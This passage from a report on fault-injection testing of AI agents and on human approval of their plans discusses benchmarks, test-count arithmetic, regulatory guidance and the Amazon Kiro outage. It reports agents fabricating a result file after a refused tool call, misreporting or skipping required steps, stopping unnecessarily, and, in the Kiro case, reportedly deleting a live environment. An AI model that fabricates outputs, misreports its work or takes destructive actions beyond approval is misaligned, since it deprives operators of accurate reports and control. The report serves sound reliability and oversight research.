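5. Run the task from the same starting state with the fault and without it.
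6. Compare each final state with the acceptable ones by looking at the system, not at the agent's report.

Suppose the copying tool in the database move always stops nine-tenths of the way through and reports success. If the agent has no other tool, it can't finish the move, but it should keep every record on the old server, get the shop taking orders again, and tell the staff that the move is incomplete. If the tool fails only once, the agent should notice the gap, copy the rest and finish.

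The run without the fault shows whether the agent can do the task at all. One pair of runs isn't enough, because even fault-free runs of the same task often end differently, as they did in Kraishan's tests.

The record of what happened should come from the system the agent changes. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, kept such a record separately from the agent software's own log. Xu also tested a version of the software with its post-crash investigation switched off. That version couldn't determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that came just after a change, although the separate record showed that no change had happened twice.

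Testers also need to confirm that the fault occurred. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools, where it could delay, alter or block each reply. In 55 of the 450 runs meant to include faults, the agent never encountered one, sometimes because it answered without using a tool. Faults lowered the average task score by 60% with those runs included and by 67% without them.

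### Counting the combinations

Four kinds of fault cover most of what can go wrong with a step in the database move:

| Fault | What happens to the system | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | An error |
| Interruption | Part of the change | An error |
| Lost acknowledgement | The whole change | A timeout |
| Silent failure | Part of the change, or none | A report of success |

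With five steps and four possible faults at each, there are 5 × 4 = 20 tests with a single fault. There are 160 tests with faults at two different steps, because there are 10 pairs of steps and 4 × 4 combinations of faults for each pair. If any number of steps can have a fault, each step has five settings (no fault or one of the four), so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible runs.

A covering array needs far fewer runs because it only has to include every combination of settings for each pair of steps, or each group of three. For the five steps, covering every pair takes at least 25 runs, because two steps with five settings each have 25 combinations, and 25 runs are enough.

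This array would be nearly useless here. If one of the 25 runs is fault-free, each of the others must have faults in at least four of the five steps. An agent that sensibly stops after the second fault leaves the rest untested. It is better to run the 20 single-fault tests and the 160 pairs directly, and to drop any pair in which the first fault always ends the plan.

Covering arrays are more useful for the conditions around a fault. Suppose the testers list ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the new server is nearly full, whether the backup is on the old volume and whether the shop is busy. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but six runs cover every pair:

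- In the first run, the answer to all ten is no.
- In the other five runs, each condition is "yes" in a different set of three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three runs out of five.

Six runs can cover every pair of values for any two of the ten yes/no conditions. Every condition is "no" in the first run, and each is "yes" in a different set of three of the other five. Any two of these sets overlap, so both conditions are "yes" in at least one run. The sets also differ, so each condition is "yes" in some run where the other is "no". Testing each of the 20 single faults in all six runs takes 120 tests, instead of 20,480 for every combination of conditions.

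### How many factors real failures involve

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. The US standards institute NIST has collected evidence on this for ordinary software. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* reports a failure, found in medical device recalls, that occurred only when an altitude setting was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing all pairs of settings would catch this fault, which testing each setting separately could miss.

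One or two factors caused most of the failures that NIST examined, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that no failure needed more than six factors, across thousands of failure reports. Studies cited in LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* found that testing all pairs of factors would detect between 50% and 97% of faults.

The same article describes ten projects in which teams that tested pairs found every defect that teams choosing tests by hand found, plus additional defects in five of the projects.

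These numbers may not carry over to agents. In ordinary software, the conditions in "if" statements show a similar pattern, and most depend on only one or two variables, which may help explain why so few factors matter there (SBA Research, 2019). A language model's choice, however, can depend on anything in its prompt. The pattern may therefore hold for the tools an agent calls but not for the agent's decisions, and we can't tell from NIST's data.

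### Testing different orders of events

Covering arrays ignore order. In 2012, Rick Kuhn and colleagues described *sequence covering arrays*, sets of orderings that together include every possible order of any two or three events.

Two tests, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed, cover every ordered pair, however many events there are. If A comes before B in the first test, B comes before A in the second. Covering every ordered triple takes more tests, because three events have six possible orders and each test contains only one of them.

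Suppose four things can happen while an agent moves the database: a customer places an order (A), a scheduled backup starts (B), the new server restarts (C), and another agent changes a setting (D). There are 24 possible orders, and these six contain every order of every three events exactly once:

DABC, ADCB, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA

Ten events form 720 ordered triples. A random order contains a given triple with probability 1/6, so N random orders miss an average of 720 × (5/6)ᴺ triples. At N = 37 the average falls below one, so some set of 37 orders must contain every triple. A search program can usually find a smaller set.

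The method works better for outside events than for the plan's own steps. Only four of the 120 possible orders of the steps in the database move are valid, and reversing a valid order would delete the old volume first.

### Temporary, permanent, loud and silent faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a set of tests that varies how long a fault lasts and whether the agent receives an error. Each of its 400 tasks has one fault-free version and four faulty ones. The researchers chose the faulty steps and replies in advance, so every model faced the same faults.

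The main measure counts only runs in which the agent met the fault. An agent recovers by retrying after a temporary fault, by finding another route around a permanent one, or by stopping if no other route exists. These are the average recovery rates for nine models whose prompts warned that tools might fail:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an error | 81% | 38% |
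| The tool returns a plausible wrong answer | 28% | 18% |

Testing only with temporary errors would therefore give far too favourable a result. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap in five agent set-ups, which on average passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

In ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size among the six models with published weights was associated with 18 percentage points more success on fault-free tasks but only 5 points more recovery. Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of one model and found no sign that the larger one kept a greater share of its fault-free score. Both comparisons cover few models.

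*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) gives each tool call a chance of failing. It compared a simple agent design with one that reflects on its mistakes, both using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and the reflective one from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that the simpler retry logic is the reason, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 31 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Random faults also make the comparison less even, because an agent that makes more calls meets more faults.

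AgentChaos corrupts the language model's replies instead of the tools' replies. Its project page lists 65 fault settings and four timing patterns: one failure, failure on every call, a 30% chance of failure on each call, and three failures followed by recovery. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults lowered the success rate on one set of programming tasks by an average of 18 percentage points for the least affected agent system and 49 for the most affected. The same system lost the most with all four models tested, but the order of the other three systems varied by model.

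A handful of systems is too few to support the page's conclusion that architecture determines robustness and the model's capability doesn't. A fifth system lost less than one point, but it was tested on a different and harder set of tasks, and an agent that rarely succeeds can't lose many points.

### When recovery advice backfires

Warnings helped in ToolMaze. In tasks with temporary errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% without a warning and 75.5% with one, close to the 77% it completed when there were no faults. But a warning can help because of what it recommends or merely because it makes the agent try again.

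*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) separates these two effects. Agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, a web application for storing code and tracking issues. Each agent had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. A program then checked the files and issues, and whether the agent had done the required reading and verification.

The faults included brief rate limits (temporary refusals to accept more requests), a series of server errors, a forged verification result and a loss of permission. The main study had 1,944 planned runs: nine tasks, two agent frameworks, six conditions, three kinds of feedback, two repetitions and three models. When an agent tried to finish with something missing, it received one of the three kinds of feedback: advice listing the unfinished steps, an older version of that advice, or a neutral message inviting it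 to take another turn.

| Model | Pairs with both results | Only advice succeeded | Only the neutral message succeeded | Change with advice | Range allowing for missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 of 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.33 points | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 of 216 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 points | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 of 216 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 points | −4.63 to +11.11 |

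All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. After reading the advice, the agent called no more tools and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may have caused the agent to stop, but based on the study's results, other parts of the message could also have been the cause.

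In a separate study, advice also hurt a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which did worse with advice than without it in 17 pairs of runs and better in none. All 17 losses occurred during a series of server errors. Revised advice that also told the agent which operations had actually happened worked better, raising GPT-4o mini's correct final states from 142 of 192 to at least 161. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had little to gain from the revision because they already completed every recoverable task with a known result.

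The study also shows why a correct final state isn't always enough. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent left the right files and issues but failed the full test. All 318 lacked a valid final answer, and in 311 the agent had also skipped required reading. An agent that skips required reading may do harm on the next task if the files contain something it needs to know.

### Where the error message appears

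The position of an error message in the conversation can matter as well as its content. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this with 13 open models in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. A model normally receives an error as the result of its tool call. The researchers compared this with reporting the error in a new user message, with the failed call either kept in the history or removed.

When the error appeared in its usual place without guidance, five of six models retried the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. Restating the error in a user message made them act correctly almost every time. But removing the failed call had a serious side effect in Llama models. After errors that no retry could fix, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. These results, like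 those of Pakhomov and colleagues, are a reason to keep failures in an agent's history.

The researchers then built the last method into the software that runs the model. It raised success on ToolMaze's visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from Kraishan's study of loud and silent faults.

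In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the new method, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, two versions of the Qwen3 model wrote a made-up result file in 33% and 50% of their runs. Woo and colleagues warn that advice to retry is safe only when repeating the call can't duplicate an action, which their software can't check.

A test result therefore applies to the whole agent, including how its software presents errors. A team that changes this software has to repeat the tests even if the model stays the same.

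### How many runs are enough

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

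Injecting the fault lets a tester estimate a limit on the rate of rare accidents from relatively few trials. Suppose an acknowledgement goes missing once in every 1,000 moves. Observing 300 cases in ordinary use would take about 300,000 moves, but a tester can create all 300. If the agent mishandles at most 1% of them, accidents of this kind should affect at most one move in 100,000.

The runs must be independent, though. If a team runs each of ten tasks 30 times without a failure, a flaw that affects some tasks every time and others never could still be present in 26% of all tasks, because the 300 runs cover only ten tasks. Xu recorded 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but they all came from 42 distinct actions proposed by models. Woo and colleagues used software that always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a run would have added no evidence.

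In AgentFaultBench, a test of GPT-4o mini's results that treated the nine tasks as independent gave a p-value of 0.016 for the harm from advice. The tasks belong to three families, however, and a test that treated only the families as independent gave 0.25. That is the lowest value this test can give with three groups, whatever the size of the effect.

### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each perform the database move many times with injected faults:

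| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the move | 95% | 97% |
| Stops safely | 5% | 2.5% |
| Destroys the only complete copy | 0% | 0.5% |

Agent B succeeds more often. But if a safe stop costs $200 of staff time and losing the records costs $500,000, the average cost per move is $10 for agent A and $2,505 for agent B. A team that ran 100 tests of agent B would have a 61% chance of never seeing the loss.

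Separate measures make such differences visible:

- **Recovery given competence** is the share of tasks completed with the fault among those the agent completed without it, as in UndoBench.
- **Duplicate effects** are changes that happened more often than they should have, such as a second charge.
- **Missing effects** are required changes that didn't happen, especially where the agent reported that they had.
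- **Safe stops** should be counted separately for tasks that the agent could have finished and tasks that it couldn't. GPT-4o mini's response to a five-second rate limit was safe but unnecessary.

Severe outcomes need to be counted separately and described individually, because a percentage makes one lost database look negligible.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of *detected* failures that the system repairs. A system that detected only 10 of 100 failures and repaired all ten would score 100%, so the paper also reports the rate of silent failures among all completed outputs.

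### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Most of these tests use faults that researchers made up. Sachin Gupta based the types of error on GitLab's documentation but chose their timing himself, and he says the results can't be used to estimate how often failures occur in practice.

Iannillo and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to make the faults realistic. They collected bug reports and proposed fixes from 1,774 public projects that connect models to tools, and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 and largely agreed with each other. Of the resulting faults, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% temporary. About 71% produced an explicit error, and 19% returned wrong or malformed content.

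This mix of faults reflects the failures that people report, which may differ a lot from those that agents meet. People rarely file a bug report about a timeout that clears after a second, so temporary faults probably make up far more than 0.75% of what agents meet. Iannillo and colleagues accept that public reports favour persistent faults, and call their mix a stress test. Some of the 60% fall in scores was unavoidable with so many permanent faults, because even a perfect agent can't finish a task whose only tool is broken.

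Their program is also limited for testing plans that change things, because when it drops a call, the request never reaches the tool, so retrying can't cause a duplicate. A realistic test of a lost acknowledgement has to let the change happen and then hide the reply.

The wording of error messages may also be unrealistic. Woo and colleagues based their rules for recognising errors on messages from real programming languages and software libraries. These rules led to the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. Either ToolMaze's messages are unlike real ones or the rules had large gaps, and the study doesn't show which.

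Real faults also tend to occur together. If the new database server loses its network connection, the copying tool and the tool that counts the copied records both fail. A test that breaks only the copying tool leaves the agent with a working check that it wouldn't have in a real outage. Testers can make tests more realistic by replaying their own past incidents, with every affected tool failing at once. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly.

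## The arguments for human planning and human approval

Fault injection can show how often an agent mishandles a known kind of failure, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular plan should run on a live system. Many organisations want a person to make that decision, though they mean different things by that.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | In the database move | What the person may miss |
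|---|---|---|
| A person writes the plan and the AI carries it out | An engineer writes the five steps and the agent runs the commands | Errors in her own plan, or a step that the agent misreads |
| The AI writes the plan and a person approves the whole (*plan approval*) | The engineer reads all five steps before the first one runs | Anything that changes after she approves |
| A person approves only certain steps (*step approval*) | The agent asks before it switches traffic and before it deletes the old volume | A harmful combination that involves steps she never saw |
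| The AI acts and a person can stop it | The engineer watches the agent's log and can halt it | Any harm that happens faster than she can react |

Only the first two arrangements have a person review the whole sequence before anything happens. Step approval has the same weakness as checking tool calls one at a time, because a request to delete the old volume looks the same whether or not that volume holds the only backup. With only a stop button, the engineer would have to notice the problem before the deletion runs, and the deletion may take only a second.

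Official documents often use the terms "human in the loop", where the agent waits for a person, and "human on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* accepts either, and requires that people be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

An agent that chooses one action at a time has no full plan to approve, so plan approval also requires its developer to make it commit to one first. The arrangements can also be combined. For example, the engineer could approve all five steps in advance and still have the agent ask again before the deletion.

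### Knowledge that nobody has written down

One reason to involve the people who run a system is that they know things about it that aren't in any document. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a plan is safe depends on how its steps interact with each other and with the rest of the system.
2. Some of these connections are missing from every description that the planner or a validator uses.
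3. The system's operators know some of the missing ones.
4. An operator who reads the plan will think of the relevant one in time.

If all four are true, review by an operator catches some harmful plans that automatic checks can't.

For example, the shop's accountant may have a spreadsheet that reads figures directly from the old server every Monday. Nobody recorded this, but an operator remembers the complaints from the last time the server was down.

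The first two premises are hard to dispute, because a list of effects and preconditions is never complete. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offers some official support for the third. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. According to the guidance, industrial data often lacks rare safety-related cases, and capturing them takes the operators' expertise.

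One objection is that an operator who knows about the spreadsheet should write down what she knows. A validator could then check every plan against it, including plans that run at 3 a.m. or after she has left the company. Human review uses her knowledge only if she reads the plan and remembers the spreadsheet, which won't work for hundreds of plans a day.

Writing down how the system works is clearly worthwhile, and a rejected plan is a good occasion to do it. But people often recognise a problem only when they see a plan that would cause it, and the system keeps changing, so the description will always be somewhat out of date. Human review is therefore more valuable for unusual plans and recently changed systems than for routine work.

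The fourth premise is the weakest. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident on its retail site in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The written knowledge was wrong, as the argument predicts, but the engineer who could have corrected it acted on it.

### Buying time before an irreversible step

Another argument is that waiting preserves the operator's options. She can choose to keep or delete a volume until the agent deletes it, but not afterward. Waiting usually has a small, predictable cost, such as another week of storage fees, while a wrong deletion may destroy the whole business. If the operator is also likely to discover a mistake during the wait, the delay is worth the cost.

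Sometimes, however, waiting for approval causes irreversible loss, as when an intruder is copying customer records. The usual response is to authorise a few narrow, reversible emergency actions in advance. For example, the agent may block an account immediately but must ask before it erases the affected server. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions even when AI is used for cyber defence, where speed matters a great deal.

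Another objection is that the delay may be enough without a person's approval. If the storage company keeps every deleted volume for a week, a customer can recover from a mistake that nobody reviewed. An article about the PocketOS deletion on the legal commentary site Mondaq recommends narrower permissions and separate backups as well as human approval. It also reports that the hosting company has since added a delay before deletions.

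Where such protections are available, they are often better than approval because they don't depend on anyone's attention. But they can't recall an email or a payment to a stranger, and a week's delay helps only if someone or something notices the problem within the week.

### A checker that shares the planner's errors

A model that checks its own plan normally works from the same description and history it used to write it. If the description omits that the backup is on the old volume, the model won't learn this by rereading the description, and will approve the plan with the same mistake in it. A person may have other information, so she should be less likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

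Suppose a company has 100 harmful plans. Sixty are harmful because of a fact missing from the description, and the other 40 because the model reasoned badly from facts it had. A second copy of the model catches half of the reasoning errors. An operator catches only a quarter of the reasoning errors, but she knows half of the missing facts.

| Reviewers | Caught: missing facts | Caught: reasoning errors | Total |
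|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Two copies | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ten copies | 0 | almost 40 | almost 40 |
| The operator | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| One copy and the operator | 30 | 25 | 55 |

The company can't catch more than 40 of the plans, however many copies it adds. The table also overstates how much extra copies help, because it assumes that they make their mistakes independently. *Checking the Checkers* found that model judges tend to make the same mistakes.

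But automatic checks don't have to share the planner's errors. A validator applies the description exactly, so it would catch every plan that contradicts the description. A short program that lists the backups actually stored on the volume would catch some of the remaining faulty plans. An operator who reads only the agent's summary lacks the same fact that the second copy of the model lacks.

This objection is largely right. A check is independent if it uses separate information, and a program can have that as well as a person can. The argument therefore supports human review only where the operator knows or can find out something that no available program can check.

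The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents all use the same model and the same description, the person may be the only independent check.

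### Somebody has to answer for the result

The last argument would apply even if people were no better than software at finding errors:

1. When a plan harms people, somebody must explain what happened, compensate them and change the procedure.
2. A model can't do this. It can print an apology, but it can't pay damages or lose a licence.
3. The responsibility therefore has to fall on a person or an organisation.
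4. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a plan only if she could have understood it and refused it.

It seems to follow that any plan that could do serious harm should need approval from somebody with the authority to refuse it. CISA and its partners take a similar view of physical safety, for which they hold humans ultimately responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when several agents divide up the planning and the work, and each keeps its own log, it can be hard to find out which decision caused an error. An approval at least leaves a record of who accepted which plan and when.

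Human approval of every plan is impractical at scale. An operator who receives 200 plans a day and needs ten minutes for each has 33 hours of reading to do. She will approve most of them unread, then take the blame for plans that her approval made no safer. A company could instead hold a manager responsible for deciding which kinds of work its agents may do without review, just as the maker of a lift is responsible for its safety without approving every trip.

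The fourth premise supports this objection. An operator who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse a plan can't fairly be held responsible for it. So the argument shows that every kind of plan needs a named owner, but it supports individual approval only where the approver can do the job properly.

Approvers also have a personal reason to care about this. If an AI system causes harm, it will matter under the EU's AI Act how closely the overseer followed the instructions supplied with the system, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

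### When review pays

Three of the four arguments depend on how much harm a review prevents and what it costs. A simple rule compares the two. Let q be the chance that a plan is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful plan, and L the loss if it runs. Let K be the cost of the review and D the cost of the delay. Review pays when

q × c × L > K + D

Suppose an engineer reviews the plan for the database move the day before it starts. She estimates a 2% chance that the plan would destroy the shop's records, which would cost the shop $500,000, and she expects to catch half of such plans. The review is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $5,000. Two hours of her time cost $200, and keeping both servers for an extra day costs $50, so the review is worth 20 times what it costs.

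The estimates don't have to be accurate. At a cost of $250, the review pays as long as the engineer catches more than one harmful plan in 40, because the break-even value of c is

(K + D) / (q × L) = $250 / $10,000 = 2.5%

The timing of the review matters much more. If the agent asks for the same two-hour review after it has stopped new writes, and the shop loses $3,000 of sales an hour, the cost rises to $6,200. The review then costs more than it is expected to save, even though it is just as likely to find the error.

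Review can cost more than it saves, no matter when it happens. Suppose an agent resizes product photographs and keeps the originals. Perhaps 5% of its plans go wrong, and restoring the originals costs $20 of somebody's time. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad plans saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.80 per plan, but the three minutes she spends on each plan cost $5. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 per plan. Reviewing 1,000 plans a day would also take 50 hours of work each day.

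If the agent doesn't keep the originals, and replacing the photographs would cost $10,000, the same review is worth $400. So a team should first check whether the originals exist. Keeping copies is probably cheaper than reviewing the plans or replacing the photographs.

Better automatic checks reduce the value of human review because they leave fewer harmful plans to catch, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Suppose a validator removes nine-tenths of the harmful plans for the database move, so that q falls from 2% to 0.2%. If the engineer still catches half of the rest, her review is worth $500. If she catches only a tenth, it is worth $100, which is less than it costs.

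The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting good plans. If a reviewer rejects 10% of good plans and each takes $500 of work to resubmit, that adds about $49 to the average cost of a review. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. A shop with $300,000 in the bank wouldn't survive the larger loss, so it should be willing to pay more than $10,000 to avoid that risk.

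The hardest number to estimate is c, because a team rarely learns about the errors that its reviewers missed.

### What an approval covers after a step fails

An engineer who approves a plan agrees to a list of actions, and she expects the system to be in a certain state when each one runs. Suppose step 3 copies records to a new server and a later step deletes the old volume. If the copy stops nine-tenths of the way through, the deletion is still on the approved list, but she never agreed to delete the old volume while the new server lacked a tenth of the records.

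It is safer to approve an action together with its conditions: "Delete the old volume if the new server has every record, the latest backup can be restored, and no program uses the volume." Ordinary software can check these conditions just before the deletion. If any of them fails, the approval doesn't apply, even though the command hasn't changed.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a similar problem with permissions. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit the outdated decision. An approved plan can become outdated even without an attacker, for example if somebody changes the system between approval on Friday and execution on Monday.

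A team could use several rules for when an agent has to ask again. Four events in the database move show how they differ:

| The agent asks again … | The copying tool times out before it starts, and the agent reruns it | The copy is incomplete, but the tool reports success | The new server is full, and the agent wants to delete files there | Another team starts using the old volume over the weekend |
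|---|---|---|---|---|
| after every reported failure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| when its list of actions changes | No | No | Yes | No |
| when the next step needs a fact that turns out to be false | No | Yes, if something checks | Yes | Yes, if something checks |
| before any deletion, cost or system outside the approved plan | No | No | Yes | No |
| 24 hours after the approval | No | No | No | Yes |

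Asking the engineer what to do after every reported failure interrupts them for a harmless retry and misses the incomplete copy, the most dangerous of the four events. In a 100-step plan where 2% of calls fail, it also produces an average of two requests per run.

Having the agent ask a person when a fact the plan depends on is false works best here, but somebody has to have listed the right facts and something has to check them. The agent shouldn't be the only thing that checks, because agents often don't check and may be wrong about what they have done. The joint guidance recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that judges for itself whether the situation has changed enough to ask would be making much of that decision.

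The rules also work well together. A team could let the agent repeat idempotent steps by itself, have separate software check the conditions of each important step, and use the limit on new deletions and the 24-hour expiry to catch changes nobody thought to list.

Asking for approval again leaves the plan half finished until someone answers. If the engineer is asleep when the copy fails, the shop can't take orders until she replies. The original approval should therefore specify what the agent may do while it waits. The agent can let the old server take orders again if the switch hasn't happened yet, or leave the new server running and keep the old volume if it has.

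Power grid operators follow similar practices with plans that people write. Before a crew repairs a high-voltage line, an engineer typically writes a switching plan that lists every operation in order, and a second person checks it. The order matters because the crew connects the line to earth for safety, and doing this while the line is still live causes a short circuit. The control room usually gives one instruction at a time, and the person at the switch repeats it, carries it out and reports the result before receiving the next. If a switch doesn't open, the crew normally stops until the control room has a revised plan. This procedure combines plan approval with a check on the real state after each step, but it is slow and needs people both in the control room and at the switch.

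### Guidance for industrial systems and agents

CISA published its guidance on operational technology on 3 December 2025 with agencies from the United States and six other countries. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they may invent plausible but false information. It also advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

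The guidance treats systems that recommend actions differently from systems that take them. Recommendations can go through a plant's existing process for approving changes. When an AI system directly influences the controls, problems can escalate before operators know about them, so the agencies want built-in points where a person intervenes. A safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor could trigger the intervention. The sensor is a good choice because its reading doesn't depend on the model's estimate of the plant's state.

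The agencies also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. This is hard because people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. Without such training, the person who approves the AI's output may no longer know enough to object to it.

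The joint guidance on agents, from May 2026, is more general. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They should also:

- classify each action by its likely impact, the chance of harm and whether it can be reversed;
- require prior approval for high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records;
- hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them;
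- set up agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person;
- decide in advance who is responsible for errors.

This is mostly step approval, so it has the same weakness. For example, taking two of the three web servers out of service could count as two low-impact actions, so nobody would review the combination. Elsewhere, the guidance states that risks often come from interactions between components and recommends methods for analysing whole systems. A simple way to apply this to approvals is to show the approver the whole plan and the current state with every request.

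None of this is binding. CISA's partners and the authors of the agent guidance give advice, and an organisation can ignore it.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will impose legal duties. Its Article 14 covers human oversight, but only of "high-risk" systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

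- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve anything in advance, so an agent that acts under supervision could comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and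 asylum.

A stop button gives little protection against short, irreversible actions. An agent may finish deleting a shop's only records before an overseer reaches the button, and she can't reverse the deletion. The requirement to halt in a safe state is more useful for multi-step plans, because stopping halfway can be dangerous. A provider has to work out in advance what state would be safe at each stage.

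Companies don't have to comply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Not every AI system in these sectors counts as high-risk, and an agent that moves an online shop's database normally wouldn't.

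The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works. Article 14 partly anticipates the problem by mentioning automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it.

### The Amazon Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to four unnamed people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers these claims and Amazon's response.

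Amazon blamed "user error", not AI. It said that somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it.

Both accounts could be true. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer involved reportedly had broader permissions than usual, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Kiro may have chosen the deletion, while the permissions let it go ahead without the usual approval. In its reply, Amazon explained the permissions but didn't mention what Kiro chose to do.

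Amazon's comparison with other tools is also incomplete. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't mean she would have. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that there is an internal review of the outage, which might settle the question. The public evidence consists of claims by anonymous sources and opposing claims by Amazon, which sells the tool.

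The case also does not show that approval would have prevented the outage, since nobody knows whether two reviewers would have rejected the plan. It does show that an approval rule depends on the permissions that enforce it. An agent that inherits the permissions of an engineer who can skip the approval can skip it too.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. If the review covers only access, an engineer could pass it and then let an agent run any plan that the permissions allow.

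The Financial Times also reported that an AI tool had been involved in a second outage. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened in another part of Amazon.

The dispute resumed in March, after several outages on Amazon's retail site. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody removed the reference before the meeting it was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents, the one with the outdated wiki, had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

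## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Whether human approval is worth the effort depends on how many harmful plans the reviewer catches. Several experiments have measured this by having people review agents' plans and actions.

### Editing a plan and checking its steps

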